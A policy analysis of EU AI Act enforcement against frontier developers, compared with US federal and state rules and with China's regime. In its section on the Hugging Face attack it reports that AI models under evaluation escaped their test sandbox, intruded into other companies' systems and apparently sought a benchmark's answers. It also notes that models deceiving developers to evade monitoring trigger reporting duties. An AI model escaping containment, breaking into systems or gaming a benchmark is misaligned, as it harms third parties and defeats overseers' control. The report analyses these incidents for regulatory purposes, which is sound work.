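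According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data, so their number is a poor measure of safety enforcement. They went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission did not write to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

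Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" could cause a dispute, because companies do not have to answer simple requests about certain AI systems. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and makes no exception for simple ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission could demand answers. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*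 reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the attack had not affected customers' other models or datasets.

More than 700 agents took part in the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hardwareluxx says they were looking for the benchmark's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its independent investigation of August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the benchmark's scoring worked.

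Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. KultureGeek attributes the incidents to a configuration error at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic. Claude used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The attack bears on the Article 55 duties to reduce the risks that arise from a model's development and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's own report could make its position worse. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) relates that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. A fine requires intent or negligence, and ignoring such a warning could count as negligence.

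OpenAI also has a defence, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying it could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's unnamed sources argue instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

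Bloomberg's version looks stronger because it concerns the developer's precautions, which Article 55 covers. An argument based on effects in the EU would require the Commission to show that an attack on Hugging Face mattered enough to the European market. The exemption may also protect some models better than others, because OpenAI could hardly describe the exercise as testing before release if a model was already on sale in Europe. According to Stan, OpenAI said that two models took part, including its flagship, Sol.

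OpenAI could also object to a fine for conduct in July on the grounds that the Commission could not yet impose one. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that poor risk assessment or weak containment continued after 2 August.

Before that date the Commission had to rely on what the companies volunteered. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The formal requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe.

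Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A request for information cannot uncover what the company itself does not know. Article 91 also covers only model providers, so the Commission can ask Anthropic about the configuration error at Irregular but cannot use the article to demand records from a testing company that provides no model.

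Another incident has a clearer link to Europe. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

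Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Act's definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law. An agent could break into a company's systems and read its files without clearly causing any of these. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

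OpenAI and Anthropic sent their latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January 2027, but the Commission had not confirmed this.

### How American retaliation raises the cost

The United States can make each step more expensive for the EU. A confidential letter about sandboxes would probably provoke little response. Formal proceedings make the dispute public, and a fine or a ban gives the White House something specific to retaliate against. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on that volume would come to about €5.3 billion a year, almost nine times the maximum fine in the example above. American importers would pay the duty at first, but European exporters would lose sales or cut their prices.

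In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and rules. That August the EU and the United States issued a joint statement that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory.

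The EU's 2025 fine against Google suggests how trade pressure could affect an AI case. In early September, news reports said that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up the fine because of the tariff talks. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied relief from steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

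On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen EU digital policy, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. These disputes were about competition and online content, so they show how Washington reacts to EU digital enforcement in general but are weaker evidence of how it would react to enforcement of AI safety rules.

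The American threat also has legal limits. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Section 301, a separate law, requires an investigation before tariffs can be imposed. In March the Trade Representative opened one into industrial overcapacity in sixteen economies, including the EU, but tariffs over the AI Act would need different findings. Even so, Bloomberg's December report warned that formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic could escalate tensions with the United States.

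Retaliation would fall mostly on people who have nothing to do with AI. A carmaker in Bavaria could lose American customers over a fine on OpenAI, and it would complain to the German government, which sits on the AI Board. The Commission may therefore want to settle even when it has good evidence.

The slow pace does not yet prove political restraint. Virkkunen told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information, and the Commission fined X two years after opening its case against the company. It would look more like restraint if the AI Office found the companies' answers inadequate and still opened no proceedings.

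### Why the EU eased some of its rules

Some EU decisions to soften AI rules have coincided with American pressure, which critics often say caused them. In February 2025 US Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and the same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers, a problem that predated the speech.

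The EU's choice of which AI rules to relax suggests that American pressure did not drive the change. The American government objected directly to the Code of Practice in April 2025, but the Commission published it in July. The Omnibus then postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the duties on frontier developers almost untouched. Those duties fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they would have been the obvious ones to relax if the EU had been responding to American pressure.

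European lobbying fits the pattern better. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The delay to the high-risk rules helps European manufacturers and the many European firms that use AI in recruitment or credit. But the companies also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models and did not get it.

In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's weak growth in technology partly on regulation, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The technical standards were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason to agree. Concerns about competitiveness and European lobbying therefore explain the Omnibus better than American threats do. Those threats may still have strengthened the case for delay, especially since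 American technology companies wanted one too. The Google case suggests that American threats have more influence over when the Commission acts against a particular company.

### Whether the rules help China

American officials argue that the EU is regulating an industry it failed to build. Most developers with systemic-risk duties are American, and the EU calculates their fines from worldwide turnover. Testing and reporting take up engineers' time. A Chinese developer that publishes its model for free and earns little in Europe has less to fear from fines, so it can largely ignore the duties that burden its American rivals.

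European officials can reply that the Act puts the same duties on Chinese developers and on Mistral. That answers the charge that the law itself discriminates, but it is less convincing on enforcement, because the Commission can put more pressure on a company with many European customers than on one with hardly any.

The claim that China gains also needs evidence that Chapter V slows American development. When Meta and Apple held products back from Europe, customers elsewhere still got them. Most large American developers signed the Code, which suggests they considered its requirements bearable.

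The Hugging Face case is also hard to present as European hostility to American business, because the victim was an American company with headquarters in New York. Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were investigating as well.

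## How American federal and state rules compete with the EU's

A developer in San Francisco weighs EU rules against what federal and state governments already require. If American rules are weak or voluntary, complying with the EU's is an added expense, and the developer has reason to resist them and ask Washington for help. If American law requires the same tests and safeguards, the developer has already done most of the work before the EU's AI Office asks about it. The EU then gets compliance more easily, but less of that compliance is due to its own rules.

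The illustrative developer from the earlier sections gives an idea of the difference. Complying worldwide costs it €145 million in the first year, so it obeys EU law only if it thinks the chance of the maximum €600 million fine is above 24%. Suppose American law required the same testing and the same safeguard, and the developer sold one model everywhere. If only €10 million of the cost then came from reports for the AI Office, a much smaller risk would be enough:

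10 / 600 ≈ 1.7%

Even a slow, understaffed regulator might manage that. But the other €135 million would be the cost of obeying American law, and the EU would have changed almost nothing about the model.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

The United States has no general AI law. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures to promote AI development (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). It did not require developers to test their models, and it directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

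Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* recounts. Republicans then tried to put a similar block into the annual defence bill but gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December 2025, President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to override these laws. Senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii have introduced a bill to repeal the order, his office announced.

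The White House argued in a March 2026 document that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but the University of Turku notes that they could not hold developers liable when others misuse their models. The White House also discouraged Congress from creating a new AI regulator. A law along these lines would remove the state rules that most resemble the EU's and put little in their place.

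The administration has also stopped a state bill without any new legal power. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's legislature is Republican, like the president, so such pressure would probably work less well in California or New York.

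In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office said the draft would wholly or partly override two Californian laws, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and one on watermarks. These are the closest Californian counterparts to the EU's public training summary and its marking rule, so the draft would have left the EU more isolated on both. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft could also override the three state laws on frontier developers, in California,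 New York and Illinois. Trahan's office instead described the bill as making those laws federal.

In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year freeze. LawAI, a research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought it should not pass unless it limited the states more narrowly and gave the federal government stronger powers. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Several cleared committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

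Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. It would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That same day, Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary agreement.

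### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's four "layers of controls and audits": technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord's lack of legal force with the fines the same companies face in Europe.

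| Subject | White House accord | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Evaluate with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests |
| Dangers named | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation |
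| Outside review | An independent auditor or evaluator working with the company | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test the model |
| Management | Independent board committee | Oversight at board level or by an independent body, under the Code |
| Serious incidents | Fix the problem | Report it to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Theft of the model | No separate commitment | Adequate cybersecurity |
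| Copyright, training summary, customer documents | Nothing | Required |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

The accord is clearer than the AI Act about what happens inside a laboratory. It covers both training and deployment, and commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". The Commission may have to argue in court that the Act's Chapter V covers the attack on Hugging Face.

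The accord's audits have an obvious weakness, because the outside auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. A filter that catches only the crudest requests for help with a weapon would pass if the company had designed it to do no more. The EU's Code also lets developers set their own limits, but the AI Office can challenge them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. The companies are to meet and develop standards among themselves.

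Still, the accord could make some European duties easier to accept. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, yet both have now promised to let an outsider assess their controls. If the assessor's work is good enough, a developer could submit it to the AI Office as part of its evidence. But the accord also lets companies argue that European checks duplicate the independent audits they already have. The accord's text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day.

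### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

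New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its original version was stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 shortly before the federal draft of June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring an audit every year from 2028.

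| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, under the Code | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework |
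| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American laws let developers decide more of what goes into their safety frameworks than the EU's Code does. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it looks for catastrophic risks and to follow its own framework, but the company can comply even if that framework commits it to little. The frameworks are published, so readers can compare them. Under the EU's Code, the most detailed material goes to the AI Office, and the public and rival researchers may never see it.

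### Which harms and incidents count

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no such thresholds and extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model that manipulated voters on a large scale could be a systemic risk in the EU, but it would hardly meet California's definition of catastrophic risk.

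The rules for reporting incidents differ just as much. If thieves copy a model's parameters and nobody is hurt, the EU's Code gives the developer five days to report it. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen parameters or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. But SB 53 also requires a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's legal definition of a serious incident has no equivalent provision, although the Code tells developers to look for loss of control.

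The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to fit into California's categories. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in the way SB 53 describes. The EU's definition is also unclear in places, but it leaves more room for Herbosch's view that the attack was reportable in Europe. A developer that used California's list to decide what to report worldwide could fail to report incidents that the AI Office expects to hear about.

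### Whether California has taken over the Brussels effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, used the term "California effect" in 1995 for the spread of the state's strict car-emission rules, and Bradford later adapted it for the EU as the "Brussels effect." According to the University of Turku, the legal scholar Wenlong Li now writes of a "New California Effect" in data protection and AI, with SB 53 among the examples.

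Other American lawmakers have copied SB 53. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes the law as "since replicated in New York and Illinois", and Utah's failed bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan as co-author, copies that threshold and SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November. For legislators in Washington, California's text is a much more convenient starting point than a European regulation with different legal concepts and little Republican support.

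That influence is over laws, and so far only inside the United States. The case that California has influenced what developers do is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks two years before SB 53 passed, so, as with the EU, it is hard to attribute developers' practices to the law. Its penalties add little pressure. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of what the illustrative developer would spend on a serious safeguard, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the fine. Small penalties are enough for SB 53 because most of its duties cost little to meet. Developers had already accepted the main one, publishing a framework.

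People anywhere can read a published framework on the developer's website, but the developer doesn't necessarily apply new safeguards everywhere. A rule is more likely to have that effect if it makes the developer change the model itself, and Article 55 comes closer to requiring this than SB 53 does.

OpenAI's lobbying suggests that California's and the EU's rules were less separate than their rivalry implies. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, the company asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with California's requirements. California did not agree. The final law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but not European ones. If California had agreed, developers could have complied with an American law by signing the Code, and the EU would have had a strong example of its influence abroad.

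National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will "set the compliance baseline" for companies in the United States. A baseline is a minimum, whereas Bradford's theory concerns the strictest rule a company cannot avoid. A developer that meets SB 53 still has to do more before it can sell in Europe. A developer that follows the Code closely already meets much of SB 53 and mainly needs to publish documents and file the additional reports California requires. California therefore has a stronger claim than the EU to have shaped American legislation, but EU rules still require more of any large developer that sells in Europe.

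### The elections and the pending federal bills

The congressional elections of November 2026 made it less likely that Congress will override state AI laws. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. WilmerHale notes that their proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles most AI legislation, has opposed overriding state laws.

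Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would leave Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. The National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility until the 2028 elections. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state rules.

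Public opinion may make some Republicans more open to AI regulation. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That month, a coalition including ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and minimum federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties, would regulate developers according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also undergo an assessment by a government-licensed private organisation. In an emergency,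 the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The bill is tougher than EU law in some respects. The Commission has no comparably clear power over a model that a company uses only internally. The bill also drops SB 53's condition that stolen parameters or a loss of control must cause injury to be reportable, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack if it counted as a loss of control. The bill is looser in other respects. Under it, risk reduction is adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer with a commercially valuable model could argue that the benefits justify considerable danger. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

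The original bill would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan has since reworked it, and Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, so the bill could lose the Republican support that made it promising.

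Two Senate bills rely on daily fines. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names Andy Kim as the third Democrat behind it. Mills reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million. That is less than the EU's maximum for a developer with €20 billion in sales, but unlike the EU's single fine, it would grow each day the violation continued.

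Warner's separate bill from July, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would make developers give a model's parameters to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine at no less than $100,000 a day while the model remains available.

### What a federal law would do to the EU's influence

A federal law that overrode state laws and required little of developers would make the EU's rules more distinctive. Companies would no longer have Californian duties that overlap with European ones, and each test they ran for the AI Office would look more like a foreign demand. The White House could then defend its threats of trade retaliation by saying that Congress had decided how American companies should behave. The EU might still influence what developers do, but this would take more enforcement and cause more conflict.

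Binding federal duties similar to the EU's would make the EU's rules easier to enforce. Cantwell proposes enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Under such a law, the AI Office could check evidence that developers had already gathered for an American audit instead of having to push for its own test. The US government would also find it harder to call such a test discriminatory while requiring it at home.

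The EU could influence such a law without getting credit for it. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how their frameworks use widely accepted international practices, and the Code, which most large American developers signed, is an obvious source of such practices. But once an American auditor asks for a practice taken from the Code, developers will follow it because of the auditor, and governments elsewhere may copy the American version.

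American and EU rules could conflict even if both aimed to test models for the same danger. If Congress adopted Warner's plan for the National Security Agency, the United States would treat a new model's parameters partly as a security matter. American officials might then object when the Commission used its power to demand access to those parameters.

Congress could help the EU's AI Office before passing any legislation. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours, the National Law Review reports. The request is not binding, but from January the new majority can issue subpoenas and question executives in public. The Commission has complained that it learned of some incidents from the press. A hearing in Washington could give it facts that OpenAI or Anthropic left out of their written answers.

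No leading federal proposal covers everything in Chapter V of the EU AI Act. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 operations and the EU's systemic-risk rules at 10^25, so models between the two thresholds would have safety duties only in Europe. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out the manipulation of people, and its safety frameworks don't deal with copyright. It would give developers an American reason to test models for biological weapons risks, but they would still follow the EU's copyright rules only because of EU law.

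## How China's rules, open models and diplomacy affect the EU's influence

Chinese AI developers answer first to Chinese regulators, whatever Congress or the European Commission decides. China had binding rules for generative AI before the EU did, and some of them resemble parts of the AI Act. Many Chinese developers release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A European company can therefore build on a Chinese model without dealing with its developer, and the EU's AI Office has far less leverage over that developer than over OpenAI or Anthropic.

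### What Chinese law requires

China has no single AI law. According to CERRE, the government issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, all building on older cybersecurity and privacy laws. The University of Turku points out that new uses of AI can appear before a rule covers them. Several government departments share oversight, which can complicate compliance.

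The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

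In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out what the assessment measures. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on a sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The document lists 31 risks, starting with threats to "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination and breaches of business secrets and privacy. The document is formally only advice, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to register.

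China requires a check before a model launches, whereas Chapter V of the EU's AI Act lets developers decide for themselves when a model is ready. But the Chinese check mostly concerns what a chatbot says, so a model could pass by giving acceptable political answers and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

Chinese and EU rules are closest on labelling. Since September 2025, Chinese providers have had to put a visible label on much AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The EU's AI Act also requires marks that software can read, as well as visible disclosure of deepfakes, but it does not require platforms to check for these marks.

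China has gone further than the EU in regulating chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Its rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and bans some harmful manipulation, but it has no detailed rules on emotional dependence.

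China's guidance on the most severe AI risks is advisory, while the EU has binding law. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also warns that open models can make misuse easier. These concerns overlap with those in the EU's Code of Practice, but the framework does not require anyone to test models for them and sets no fines for failing to do so. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not specify any tests.

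| Subject | China | Binding in China? | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Yes | Developer decides when a general-purpose model is ready |
| Generated content | Visible labels and metadata; platforms check | Yes | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes |
| Human-like chatbots | Special rules since July 2026 | Yes | Chatbot must identify itself as AI; ban on some manipulation |
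| Training data | Lawful sources and respect for intellectual property | Yes | Copyright policy and public summary |
| Weapons and loss of control | Safety Governance Framework | No | Binding duty to assess and reduce systemic risk |

### Who answers for a downloaded model

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. R1 builds on DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

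6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance because the model was on the market before the duties began. Suppose instead DeepSeek published a new model of the same size today.

DeepSeek would be the provider if it published the parameters for download in Europe as part of its business, even if it charged nothing. Because the licence is open, DeepSeek would not need to prepare documents for the AI Office or business customers, or appoint a representative in the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, these exemptions apply only to licences that allow free use, so a licence that bans commercial use or caps the number of users does not qualify.

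If a software company in Lyon downloads DeepSeek's model and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of French legal text, the training takes about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. The Lyon company would have to train on about five trillion tokens to pass that threshold. It is responsible for the legal assistant it sells, including any high-risk duties from December 2027, but it doesn't have to evaluate the model in DeepSeek's place.

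If the Commission found that DeepSeek had no copyright policy, it would therefore have to pursue DeepSeek. National authorities can enforce a fine against DeepSeek's assets in the EU, but the EU treaties give them no way to collect it in China. The Commission could also order DeepSeek to withdraw the model, and a platform such as Hugging Face might take down the files, but the copy in Lyon would still work.

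If the model counted as a systemic risk, the open-source exemptions would no longer apply, and DeepSeek would have to appoint a representative and meet all the safety duties in Article 55. But the Commission would have hardly any more power than before to make DeepSeek comply. The Lyon company's position would change little.

A developer can also use its licence to keep its model out of Europe. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model, released in December 2024, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. The Commission can then fine that company, but the company may be a small firm that cannot explain how the developer trained the model.

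Chinese law can also affect models used outside China. A developer that trains a model to avoid forbidden political answers in China may publish the same model elsewhere, because making a second version costs money. Bradford's theory explains this just as it explains Anthropic's worldwide watermark. But the effect is weaker for open models, because users can retrain them to undo it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Users can remove safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks in much the same way, including those a developer added to satisfy the EU.

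### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this problem matters depends on how capable open models are. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put them about four months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that they trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures China alone, since American and European companies publish open models too.

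Suppose OpenAI finds in January that a new model can carry out a difficult cyberattack, and the company adds filters to comply with the Code. By these estimates, an open model with similar skills would appear between May and August, and anyone with enough computing power could run it without filters. Three months passed between the Commission's first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and the companies' latest replies. An open model could close most of the gap in that time.

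Rules aimed at a few closed developers can still be worth having. A few months' warning gives software companies time to fix the flaws a new model can find. Closed developers also encounter new dangers first, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The estimates may overstate how useful open models are to an attacker, because a model can do well on tests and still fail at long tasks. The largest open models also need expensive hardware.

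But the benefit is mostly delay. If the Code leads OpenAI to withhold a capability permanently, that protects Europeans only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The EU would then depend on defences that Chapter V does not provide and that work against any model, such as software patches and controls on companies that synthesise DNA.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

European regulators have more power over a Chinese chatbot service than over a Chinese model's downloadable parameters. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

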